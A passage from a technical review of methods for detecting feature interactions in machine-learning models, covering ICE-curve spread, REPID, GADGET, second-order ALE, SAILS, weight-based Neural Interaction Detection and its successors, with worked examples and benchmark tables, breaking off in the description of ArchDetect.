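In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) showed that the size of a feature's main effect can change how its interactions are ranked. They simulated four features spread evenly between −1 and 1, with x1 and x3 interacting equally strongly with x2, and fitted a linear model containing the correct terms. When the main effects were equal, x1 and x3 got the same score on average. After they cut the coefficient of x1 from 1 to 0.1, partial dependence variance ranked x1 below x3, while the H-statistic ranked it above. The cut makes the slope of x1 equal to 0.1 + x2, which changes sign as x2 varies, while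 the slope of x3 is 1 + x2, which doesn't. By the formula for partial dependence variance, this lowers the score of x1 by about a quarter.

### Spread among ICE curves

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show the direction and shape of each effect. Each curve plots the model's prediction for one row of the data as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. If x1 doesn't interact with any other feature, its ICE curves are parallel, because the other features can only shift them up or down. Non-parallel curves are therefore evidence of an interaction.

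Before measuring the spread of the curves, we have to remove their vertical shifts. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the example model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2. The ICE curve of x1 for one row is a + x2 + x3 + a·x2, where a is the value we vary. Two rows with different values of x3 have curves at different heights, though x3 doesn't interact with anything. Subtracting each curve's own mean removes this difference. If a averages to zero, this leaves a + a·x2, and subtracting the average of all the centred curves then removes the main effect of x1 too.

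Take the model x1·x2 and three rows with x2 equal to 0, 1 and 5, and vary x1 over 1, 2 and 3:

| Row | x2 | ICE curve | Centred ICE curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| C | 5 | 5, 10, 15 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Average | | 2, 4, 6 | −2, 0, 2 |

At x1 = 1, the squared distances from the average centred curve are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. At x1 = 2 they are all zero, and at x1 = 3 they add up to 14 again, so the total spread is 28.

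This spread is closely related to the one-against-all H-statistic. If the grid consists of the values of x1 in the data, the difference between a row's centred curve and the average curve is, apart from a constant, the quantity squared in the numerator of H. The ICE spread uses this difference along the whole curve, while H uses it only at the row's own value of x1.

Comparing slopes is an alternative to centring, because a vertical shift doesn't change them. In the example, the slopes are 0, 1 and 5. Plotting the slopes' standard deviation against x1 also shows where the interaction occurs. For instance, if the interaction begins only above x1 = 2, all the slopes are equal below that point.

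The spread takes little compute because it needs one set of curves per feature, not per pair. With a grid of 20 values, 10,000 rows and 100 features, it takes 20 million predictions. Partial dependence variance for all 4,950 pairs on a 20 by 20 grid takes about 20 billion.

The spread cannot show which partner feature causes it. If the model were x1·x3 instead, and x3 had the values 0, 1 and 5 in the three rows, the curves and the total of 28 would be the same. Colouring the curves by a second feature sometimes reveals the partner, but the plot becomes hard to read when several features are involved.

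### Splitting the data to find the partner

If x2 is the partner, rows with similar values of x2 should have similar curves. Several methods therefore identify partners by looking for groups of rows whose ICE curves are nearly parallel.

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters a feature's ICE curves by their slopes. It explains each cluster by fitting a decision tree with a single split to separate the cluster's rows from all the others. If the split gives the rule "working day = no", for example, then working day is the feature's interaction partner. The method then merges clusters that have nearly the same rule and plots each cluster's average curve next to the partial dependence curve.

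Because the method forms clusters before it looks for a feature to explain them, a cluster may not correspond to any simple rule, and the rules for different clusters may overlap. The user also has to choose the number of clusters. Herbinger and colleagues ran VINE on a simulated example in which the slope of x2 depends on x1 and x3. With two clusters, VINE divided the curves sensibly by x3. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, it left curves with clearly different slopes in the same group.

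REPID, their own method, chooses the rule and the groups at the same time. It tries every threshold on every other feature, divides the rows in two at each one, and adds up the ICE spread within the two groups. It keeps the split with the smallest total, then repeats the procedure inside each group. In the three-row example, splitting between x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 reduces the spread from 28 to 16. Splitting between 1 and 5 reduces it to 1, so REPID chooses that split. A partner's importance is the share of the original spread removed by splitting on it, which is 27/28 here, or 96%.

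In the simulated example, the slope of x2 takes four values:

| | x1 ≤ 0 | x1 > 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x3 = 1 | −8 | 0 |
| x3 = 0 | 8 | 16 |

Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to 500 rows from this function. REPID split first on x3, then split both halves on x1. The importances were 0.835 for x3 and 0.14 for x1, and the splits removed 97.5% of the spread. In the true function, x3 accounts for 80% of the variance of the slopes and x1 for 20%, so REPID ranked the two features correctly and its shares are close. The shares may differ because the forest did not fully learn the weaker interaction.

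Results on real data are less clear. For a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic, the main interaction partners of age were sex (0.28), passenger class (0.17), fare (0.13) and port of embarkation (0.06). Together they removed 64% of the spread in the effect of age, leaving more than a third unexplained. The regional curves still show that predicted survival falls steeply between birth and the age of 20 to 30 for men in the middle and lower classes, but is high at every age for women in the upper and middle classes.

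Main effects don't influence REPID, since centring removes them. But each importance is a share of the spread in one feature's effect, so REPID has a problem in common with the H-statistic. In the model 10x1 + x1·x2 + εx3·x4 from the previous section, with every feature −1 or 1, splitting on x4 removes all of the spread in x3's effect, however small ε is. So x4 has an importance of 1 for x3, just as x2 has for x1. The shares are useful for ranking the partners of one feature, but to compare different features we also need the spread itself.

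REPID finds a separate set of regions for each feature of interest. GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects*, finds one set for several features by adding up their spreads before choosing a split. It also works with other measures of a feature's effect on a row, such as the slopes used in ALE. One test used a function in which x1 has a slope of 3 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. A neural network trained on 500 rows had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for x1, which would suggest that x1 is irrelevant. GADGET split at x3 = −0.003 and removed 98.6% of the spread. A single line describes x1's effect well within each half, rising in one and falling in the other.

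Splitting the rows into regions works well for effects that switch at a threshold, as in this test, but a smooth interaction needs more regions. For x1·x2 with x2 evenly distributed over its range, splitting the rows into k equal regions of x2 leaves 1/k² of the spread in x1's effect, which is 25% for two regions and about 6% for four. More regions describe the model better but give the reader more curves to compare.

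### Second-order ALE

Both partial dependence surfaces and ICE curves may combine feature values that don't realistically occur together. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), which use only small changes near actual rows. The one-feature version divides the range of x1 into intervals. For each row in an interval, it subtracts the prediction at the interval's lower end from the prediction at its upper end, keeping the row's other features fixed. It then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to form the curve.

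Second-order ALE does the same with mixed differences. Let u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on be the interval boundaries for x1, and v(0), v(1), v(2) and so on those for x2. Together they divide the plane into rectangular cells. For a row i in cell (k, m), let w(i) be its values on all the other features. The finite difference is

Δ(i) = f(u(k), v(m), w(i)) − f(u(k−1), v(m), w(i)) − f(u(k), v(m−1), w(i)) + f(u(k−1), v(m−1), w(i))

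This is the mixed difference between the corners of the cell, in the context of row i. The average over the rows in the cell is D(k, m). Accumulation adds up the averages of all the cells below and to the left:

A(k, m) = sum of D(r, s) over all r ≤ k and s ≤ m

The accumulated surface is zero along its left and lower edges because the addition starts there, so it still contains main effects. To remove them, we compute the surface's own one-feature ALE curves, subtract both from the surface, and then subtract the mean. After this double centring, the surface has a mean of zero and no ALE main effect for either feature.

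For example, take the model x1·x2 with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 for both features. Each of the four cells has sides of length 1, so its mixed difference is 1. If the features are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 2, their main effects on the accumulated surface are x1 and x2, apart from constants, and the centred surface is (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1). Each entry below shows the accumulated value followed by the centred one:

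| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 = 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → −1 |
| x1 = 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| x1 = 2 | 0 → −1 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 1 |

Some cells may contain no rows. With 20 intervals per feature there are 400 cells, and 1,000 rows scattered uniformly at random would leave about 33 of them empty. Correlated features leave many more empty. An empty cell has no average, but the sums for all cells above and to the right of it need one. The usual remedy is to copy the average from the nearest cell that contains data and to blank out the empty cell in the plot. If the copied value is wrong, the error carries into all the later sums, even those for cells with plenty of rows. Wider intervals leave fewer cells empty but show the interaction in less detail.

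ALE is mainly a plotting method, but the mean square of the centred surface works as a score, much like the interaction energy. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that the plotted surfaces are hard to read and that the user has to know beforehand which pairs to look at.

### Effects that average out

The following table shows the measures for three models whose features are independent and are −1 or 1 equally often. The last two columns are mean squares over the rows and feature values.

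| Model | H² for x1 and x2 | Partial dependence variance | ICE spread of x1 | Second-order ALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1·x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10x1 + x1·x2 | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1·x2·x3 | 0/0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two models contain the same interaction. ICE spread and second-order ALE give it the same score in both models, but H² and partial dependence variance change with the main effect, one rising as the other falls.

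In the third model, the earlier example of cancellation, the mixed difference of x1 and x2 is 4 when x3 = 1 and −4 when x3 = −1. By symmetry, the partial dependence surface is flat for every pair, so H² is zero divided by zero. Second-order ALE also fails, because it averages the mixed differences within each cell. Squaring each row's mixed difference before averaging would give 16 instead of 0.

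Half of the ICE curves for x1 rise from −1 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to −1. These opposite effects cancel in the curves' average, the partial dependence curve, which is flat. The ICE curves still reveal the interaction because their spread is measured before averaging.

If x3 is instead 1 in three rows out of four, the cancellation is only partial, and the surface for x1 and x2 becomes x1·x2/2. The second-order ALE score is then 0.25, even though the mixed difference is still 4 or −4 in every row.

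Splitting methods detect the spread in a feature's effect but can have trouble identifying which features it interacts with. In x1·x2·x3, the slope of x1 is x2·x3. Among the rows with x2 = 1, half the slopes are still 1 and half are −1, so splitting on x2 removes none of the spread. Splitting on x3 doesn't help either. The curves are parallel only within the four groups formed by splitting on both features. A method that picks the best single split at each step therefore has no basis for its first choice, and on real data chance would decide it.

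Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET removes all the spread after enough splits, as long as the features it may split on include every partner. This is consistent with the example because the proof doesn't require every split to reduce the spread. Their own test of higher-order effects was easier because the first split was obvious. The slope of x1 depended on four other features in a hierarchy, but it averaged 2.5 when x3 was negative and −3.5 when x3 was positive. GADGET found this split in all 30 repetitions. Using ICE curves, it then found the correct second splits in 90% of repetitions for boosted trees. For a random forest, it found the correct second split in 63% of repetitions on one branch and 73% on the other.

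### SAILS

SAILS, which Heiß and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the slopes but replaces regions with smooth curves. The user picks a feature, say x1, and the method divides its range into intervals. For each row in an interval, it computes the slope of x1 close to the row's actual value by dividing the change in prediction between the interval's two ends by the interval's width.

In the model x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the slope of x1 is 3x1² + 0.5x2. Within a narrow interval of x1, the first term is nearly constant, so the slopes differ between rows almost entirely because of x2. In general, when x1 is held fixed, any variation in its slope must come from interactions.

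To find the source of the variation, SAILS fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, that predicts the slopes in an interval from the other features. The surrogate is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one smooth curve per feature. In the example, the curve for x2 would be a straight line with slope 0.5, and the curve for an irrelevant x3 would be flat. A curve that isn't flat indicates that its feature interacts with x1, and the curve's shape shows the form of the interaction.

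The detection rule has four steps:

1. In each interval, run an F-test for each feature of whether all the coefficients of its curve are zero. This gives one p-value per feature and interval.
2. Combine a feature's p-values across the intervals with the harmonic mean, the number of p-values divided by the sum of their reciprocals.
3. Adjust the results for the number of features tested, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.
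4. Report the features whose adjusted value is below 0.05.

The harmonic mean can be small even if only one interval has a very small p-value. If 18 intervals have a p-value of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the result is 19/1,036, or about 0.018. The final values are not true p-values, because an F-test assumes random noise and the slopes come from a fixed function with no noise. Heiß and colleagues therefore call the rule a heuristic, and the threshold of 0.05 doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate.

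They tested it on a known function of nine features, using 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions. Five features interacted with x1, and three were irrelevant. With independent features and only two-way interactions, the rule gave low values to all five partners and produced very few false positives. In a harder version they added x1·x2·x3, cos(πx1x2x4) and x1²·x5·x6². False positives became slightly more common, and the values for the weakest partner, x5, moved a little closer to the threshold. Heiß and colleagues report these error rates in words and box plots, without figures, and describe them as acceptably low throughout. (Correlated features raise separate questions.)

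These results provide little evidence about whether SAILS can detect interactions that exist only at higher order. If the model is x1·x2·x3 and the features are independent and symmetric around zero, the slope of x1 is x2·x3. The best fit to that slope using a curve in x2 plus a curve in x3 is flat, so SAILS should miss both partners. The test included x1·x2·x3, but it also included x1·x2 and x1·exp(x3), so both partners were detectable without the three-way term.

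Heiß and colleagues suggest checking how well the surrogate fits, since a poor fit would point to higher-order interactions. But in their simulations this check was unlikely to reveal a poor fit. With 19 intervals, each surrogate fitted up to 56 coefficients (seven spline functions for each of eight features) to about 53 rows. Its average R² was 1.000 even with the higher-order terms included. They acknowledge that a score computed on the fitted rows cannot detect overfitting. Scoring the surrogate on held-out rows would be a better check.

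Detections are harder to verify in fitted models. SAILS often reported every feature as an interaction partner in a support vector machine, which can combine all its inputs smoothly. The model may really contain those interactions even though the function that generated the data does not.

In a similar example with real data, Heiß and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict hourly power consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, and chose solar radiation as the feature of interest. SAILS reported all six other features as interaction partners, with values from about 10⁻²⁵⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Reporting every feature isn't very informative, but the fitted curves show how radiation interacts with temperature. The model predicts extra consumption when both are low, which Heiß and colleagues attribute to lighting and heating, and when both are high, which they attribute to cooling.

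## Reading interactions from a neural network's weights

All the detectors so far work from a model's predictions. Neural Interaction Detection (NID) instead scores feature pairs from a neural network's weights, which anyone with access to the model can inspect. Tsang and colleagues introduced NID in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias and applies a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.

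### Why interacting inputs share a unit

If a group of inputs interacts, at least one hidden unit must depend on all of them. Suppose no unit does. Then every unit in the last hidden layer leaves out at least one input in the group. We can sort these units by the first input they leave out and add up the units in each set, using the output weights. The output is the sum of the resulting functions, each of which leaves out a member of the group, so by definition the inputs don't interact.

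In practice this rules out few interactions. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so almost every unit depends on almost every input. NID therefore has to measure how strongly inputs combine at a unit and how much that unit affects the output.

### The score

For a pair of features, the score is

NID(1,2) = sum over first-layer units i of z(i) · min(|w(i,1)|, |w(i,2)|)

Here w(i,1) and w(i,2) are the weights from x1 and x2 into unit i, and z(i) is the unit's influence on the output. To compute z(i), we multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and add the products. In matrix form, z is the row of absolute output weights multiplied by the absolute weight matrices of the hidden layers, from the last back to the second.

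For example, a network might have three inputs, first-layer units A, B and C, and second-layer units D and E. The weights from A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.5 into D, and 1, 0.5 and 0 into E. The output is 2D − E. The absolute values of the weights from A to the output multiply to 2 through D and 1 through E, so A's z is their sum, 3. The same calculation gives 0.5 for B and 1 for C.

| Unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Weight from x3 | z | x1 and x2 | x1 and x3 | x2 and x3 |
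| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | | | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |

Unit B has the largest incoming weights, but it has little influence on the output, so the pair x2 and x3 ranks second.

The value z is an upper bound on a unit's influence. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a unit is a sum over paths, where each term is the product of the weights and activation function slopes along the path. ReLU slopes are 0 or 1, so the derivative can't be larger than z, the sum of the absolute weight products. In the example, raising A by 1 changes the output by 2 if only D is active, by −1 if only E is active and by 1 if both are. The bound is larger, at 3, because it adds the absolute values of both paths' contributions and ignores their opposite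 signs.

### Why the minimum

Tsang and colleagues considered six ways to combine the incoming weights: the maximum, the root mean square, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the minimum. They wanted a measure that is zero when any of the weights is zero, never falls when a weight grows, and responds little when an already large weight grows further. The first requirement excludes the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean. For weights of 5 and 0, for example, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 even though the unit uses only one feature.

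To choose among the rest, they trained networks on ten test functions and counted how many true interactions each measure ranked above its first false one. The minimum did best. They also worked out a simple case, the unit ReLU(a1x1 + a2x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The best quadratic approximation to this unit has a product term x1x2 whose coefficient has the absolute value

¾ · (1 − m²/(5M²)) · m

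where m is the smaller and M the larger of |a1| and |a2|. The bracket lies between 0.8 and 1, so the coefficient is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the minimum. Raising one weight from 1 to 10 while the other stays at 1 increases the coefficient by only 25%.

### Where the score and the function disagree

That calculation covers a single unit with no bias. With several units, or with a bias, the score can be far from the network's actual interaction. In the table, s stands for x1 + x2, and the mixed difference compares each feature at −1 and 1.

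| Network | NID score | Mixed difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(s) | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) | 2 | 4 |
| ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(s) − 0.9·ReLU(−s) | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(s + 3) | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1) | 0 | 1 |

The third network computes x1 + x2. When s is positive, the first unit outputs s and the second outputs 0. When s is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −s, which the output weight of −1 turns back into s. The network has no interaction, but each unit has incoming weights of size 1 and a z of 1, so the score is 2. The second network, which computes the absolute value of s and has a strong interaction, gets the same score because the two networks differ only in the sign of one output weight, and NID discards signs.

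Tsang and colleagues give this counterexample themselves, and consider exact cancellation highly unlikely because trained weights fluctuate randomly. However, near-cancellation is enough to make the score misleading. The fourth network has a tenth of the interaction of ReLU(s) but scores almost twice as high. A network could plausibly learn this, since an opposing pair of ReLU units is one of the simplest ways to build a straight line.

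The other simple way to get a false interaction is a unit that is always active, as in the fifth network. Its input s + 3 is positive for all x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, so the ReLU is linear over that range, but NID ignores biases and still gives a score of 1. NID makes the opposite error on the sixth network, where the inputs interact but first meet in the second layer, because it checks only the first. Tsang and colleagues chose this restriction for speed and found it sufficient in their tests.

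The score also depends on the units of the inputs. Converting a distance from kilometres to metres makes its values a thousand times larger, so a network needs weights a thousand times smaller on that input to make the same predictions. In ReLU(s), that change to x1 would lower the score from 1 to 0.001. Features should therefore have the same scale before training.

### Training a network so that its weights are readable

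NID works better if the network's units specialise. One way Tsang and colleagues encourage this is by adding an L1 penalty to the training objective, a constant multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero unless the weight reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without such a penalty, small weights throughout the network would give every pair of features a score. The type of penalty seems to matter little, since the average accuracy of the ranking varied only from 0.93 to 0.95 in a comparison of six.

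The method also adds a small separate network for each feature and sums its output with that of the main network. A plain network has to represent main effects in its shared hidden units, which may have weights from several features, as in x1 + x2 above. The L1 penalty applies only to the main network, so training can reduce the penalty by putting main effects in the one-feature networks.

### Larger groups and the cutoff

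NID uses a greedy search to choose which groups to score, because 30 features form more than a billion groups of two or more and scoring them all is impractical. At each first-layer unit, it sorts the features by absolute weight and takes the top two, the top three and so on up to all of them. A group's score at that unit is the unit's z multiplied by the smallest absolute weight in the group, and NID adds up each group's scores across units. With 140 units and 30 features, this produces at most 4,060 groups.

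In the worked example, the top two features are x1 and x2 at unit A, x2 and x3 at unit B, and x1 and x3 at unit C. These pairs score 3, 1.5 and 1. The three features together score only 0.5, all from unit C, because A and B each give one feature a weight of zero.

A real three-way interaction tends to rise in this ranking. Suppose three units, each with a z of 1, have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 on x1, x2 and x3, assigned in a different order in each unit so that each has a different top pair. Each pair then scores 0.9, while the triple gets 0.8 from every unit, for a total of 2.4. Once a group ranks above its subsets, NID can drop the subsets as redundant.

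The ranking doesn't show how many groups to keep. To find a cutoff, Tsang and colleagues train a cutoff model, which adds up the outputs of small networks, one for each feature and one for each selected group. They start with no groups, add them in order of rank, and stop when the model predicts validation data as well as the full network.

On four real datasets, the groups selected this way closed almost all of the gap between a model with no interactions and the full network. For California house prices, two groups closed 99% of the gap, with longitude and latitude ranked first. The method used 12 groups for bike rentals and 11 for a particle physics dataset. For recognising letters from 16 features, NID selected one group containing all 16.

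That last result shows a weakness of the cutoff. A network that takes all 16 features can match the full model whatever the real interactions are, so good predictions don't confirm that the group is right. The same is true of any group that is too large. If only x1 and x2 interact, a group of x1, x2 and x3 predicts just as well. The cutoff can also drop a real interaction that is too weak to improve the predictions.

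NID's greedy search tends to merge overlapping pairs, as in x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, into a single three-way interaction, even though NID often ranks such pairs perfectly when it scores only pairs. Tsang and colleagues don't know whether the search fails to separate the pairs or the network has learned something close to a three-way interaction.

### The ten test functions

The 2018 experiment compared NID with earlier detectors on ten functions, F1 to F10, each with ten features. Later researchers have reused these functions as a benchmark. For example, F5 is 1/(1 + x1² + x2² + x3²) + √exp(x4 + x5) + |x6 + x7| + x8x9x10. Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 rows from each function and used a third each for training, validation and testing. Their networks had four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. They trained ten networks per function and left out the best and worst results.

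They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Every pair inside a larger interacting group counts as a true pair. The table also includes Additive Groves, the tree-based detector of Sorokina and colleagues, and the H-statistic computed on RuleFit, the rule-based model of Friedman and Popescu.

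| Function | Interacting groups | Additive Groves | H-statistic | NID, plain network | NID, with one-feature networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | {1,2,3}, {3,5}, {2,7}, {7,8,9,10} | 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| F2 | same as F1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5,7,8} | 1 | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1 |
| F4 | same as F3, and {1,4} | 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F5 | {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {8,9,10} | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
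| F6 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,8}, {8,9,10} | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | {1,2}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,6,7,8}, {7,9} | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | {1,2}, {3,5,6}, {3,4,5,7}, {7,8,9} | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F9 | {1,2,3,4,5}, {5,6}, {6,7,8}, {9,10} | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | {1,2}, {3,5,7}, {4,5}, {7,9} | 1 | 0.88 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

NID's lead over Additive Groves comes mostly from functions F5 and F6. On the other eight, Additive Groves averages 0.93, and NID averages 0.91 with the plain network and 0.93 with the one-feature networks. NID was also orders of magnitude faster. NID leads the H-statistic by more, but part of that gap may come from the underlying models, since the H-statistic used a RuleFit model rather than the neural network.

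The one-feature networks raised the AUC on F4 from 0.85 to 0.996. Tsang and colleagues attribute the gain to the function's main effects, x9 and 1/(1 + x10²), which a plain network would mix with other features. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain network scored 0.999 on F3, which has the same two main effects and differs from F4 only in lacking the term (x1x4)².

On F6, the one-feature networks lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. The function contains √(x8² + x9² + x10²). When one of these features is close to −1 or 1, this term is close to a constant plus ½x8² + ½x9² + ½x10², which is a sum of main effects. The mixed difference from moving x8 and x9 from 0 to 1 is −0.10 when x10 is 1, compared with −0.59 when x10 is 0. The one-feature networks learned almost exactly these parabolas, so little of the interaction was left in the main network for NID to detect.

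Some of the pairs that the benchmark labels as interacting do so only weakly or not at all. Gao and Sun measured the interaction strength of all 104 pairs on a version of the data with features between 0 and 1, and found that 40 were below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Two had no interaction. For example, |x6 + x7| equals x6 + x7 on that range, so a detector is correct to leave out the pair.

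NID did less well in a test with 200 features, where every interaction was a product of two to five features. It found 19% to 30% of the true groups of each size, while Shooter, a logistic regression method that assumes interactions are products, found at least 96%. The groups NID reported were always subsets or supersets of one another, so it missed interactions that didn't fit this nested pattern.

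### Later weight-based detectors

In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace the minimum with persistence, a measure from topology. They divide all absolute weights by the largest one, then lower a threshold from 1 to 0, adding each connection to the network when the threshold reaches its weight. A group of features is "born" at a hidden unit when connections link all of its members to the unit and the unit to the output. It "dies" when another feature joins. The group's score is the squared difference between its birth and death thresholds, summed over hidden units.

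For example, suppose a unit has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 from x1, x2 and x3, and a weight of 1 to the output. The pair x1 and x2 has a birth value of 0.8 and a death value of 0.3, so its score is (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25. If the weight from x3 were 0.7, the pair would score only 0.01, because the unit would combine all three features almost equally. NID would give the pair a score of 0.8 in both cases.

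On the same trained networks, persistence reached an average AUC of 0.957 on F1 to F10, compared with 0.951 for NID. The strength of the L1 penalty mattered much more than the choice of method. When Liu and colleagues made it ten times stronger, the average fell to 0.885 for persistence and 0.876 for NID, and NID's AUC on F6 fell from 0.999 to 0.74. Under the stronger penalty, the plain network had also replaced the interaction of x8, x9 and x10 with main effects, so the interaction was no longer in the weights for NID to detect.

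Liu and colleagues also prove that a small change in the weights can change a group's persistence score only by a limited amount, provided that the group appears in both networks. This limits the effect of small differences between two training runs, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by cancellation. Persistence also ignores the signs of weights, so it can report a false interaction in ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

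Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, stopped using the weights directly and measured the mixed partial derivative of the network's output. They compared three ways of averaging it over the data:

- The average of its absolute value catches interactions of either sign, but it also adds up noise.
- The absolute value of its average cancels noise, but it also cancels interactions that change sign.
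- Their own measure clusters the rows, takes the absolute value of the average within each cluster and then averages over the clusters.

Their network is Bayesian, with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Sampling from this distribution gives a range of scores for each pair of features, and they report an interaction if the 95% interval excludes zero. To measure false alarms, they shuffled the outcomes of a California housing dataset 500 times, which destroys any real interaction. The average absolute derivative flagged every pair, the absolute value of the average derivative flagged 1.5%, and the clustered measure flagged 9.7%.

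On simulated data with seven pairs of interacting features, the clustered measure found the pairs at higher noise levels than NID did on the same network. But Cui and colleagues trained that network with dropout, which switches off units at random, instead of the L1 penalty that NID relies on, so the comparison may have put NID at a disadvantage.

They also argue that a more accurate network doesn't guarantee better NID scores, while the error of their measure shrinks with the prediction error. For two evenly distributed features, the average mixed derivative over a rectangle equals the mixed difference of the values at its four corners divided by its area, so accurate predictions at the corners make the average accurate. In the cancellation example, the NID score is 2 even though the network's predictions are perfect.

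Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, point out that the mixed-derivative definition of an interaction doesn't apply to ReLU networks. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except at the joins, where it doesn't exist. Using mixed derivatives to detect interactions therefore requires a smooth activation function.

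More recent studies treat NID mainly as a fast baseline. In *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data*, Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors on simulated antibody sequences with about 215 yes/no features. NID ran several orders of magnitude faster than the others, but methods based on random forests and on logical rules were best at finding groups of three or more interacting features. They note that each hidden unit contributes only one group of each size, so a narrow first layer can miss interactions. Gao and Sun found that, on smooth networks, NID ranked pairs less accurately than methods that use the network's output.

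Building interactions explicitly into a network doesn't necessarily make its weights easier to read. The network in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) has units that multiply their inputs, but these inputs are learned mixtures of the original features. The paper therefore scores feature pairs by the average absolute mixed difference of the whole network's output. This takes four predictions per comparison and gives zero for ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), so it is also a quick way to check the top pairs in an NID ranking.

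### Why the method doesn't carry over to transformers

NID suits tabular data because each column of the first weight matrix belongs to one named feature, such as income or age. In images and text, the same object or word can appear anywhere in the input, so Liu and colleagues consider a single list of interactions for a whole image model meaningless. They adapted persistence to images by multiplying each weight by the activity of the unit it comes from, which gives a separate result for each image.

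Interactions are even harder to read from the weights of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their attention layers compute from the text how strongly each position influences the others, then multiply these strengths by other quantities that also depend on the text. A path from an input to the output therefore has no fixed weight to multiply. Two words can also interact through attention without meeting at an ordinary hidden unit. NID's z would no longer be a valid bound, because the proof requires fixed weights and activation functions with slopes of at most 1.

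Researchers have applied part of this idea to the transformer layers that resemble a multilayer perceptron, but they combine the weights with data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a layer's weights into components and scores each pair by multiplying how strongly they connect to the same units by how often both are active at the same point in the text. For each data point, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) finds the feature that contributes most to each unit and counts the other features' contributions as interaction. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) computes mixed differences across the activation function in one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. All three measure interactions between quantities inside the model, so finding which words interact requires another step.

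## Interactions in a single prediction

In text and images, the interactions that matter are usually among the words of one sentence or the parts of one picture. A local detector tests for them by changing parts of that input and recording how the prediction changes. It doesn't need access to the weights, so it works for any model, including transformers.

### ArchDetect

ArchDetect is the detector in Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?*. The user supplies a target, the input whose prediction needs explaining, and a baseline that carries no signal. For a sentence, the baseline replaces every word with the token "_". Each feature is on when it takes its value from the target and off when it takes its value from the baseline.

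For two features and a context, the strength of the interaction is the squared mixed difference:

ω(1,2) = [f(both on) − f(only x1 on) − f(only x2 on) + f(both off)]²

For numerical features, ArchDetect divides the mixed difference by the two step sizes before squaring it. For text and images, it sets both step sizes to 1.

Ideally, we would average ω over every on/off setting of the other features, but an input with 40 features has about 275 billion such contexts for each pair. ArchDetect uses only two, one with all the other features on and one with all of them off:

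score(1,2) = ½ · [ω(1,2) with the others on + ω(1,2) with the others off]

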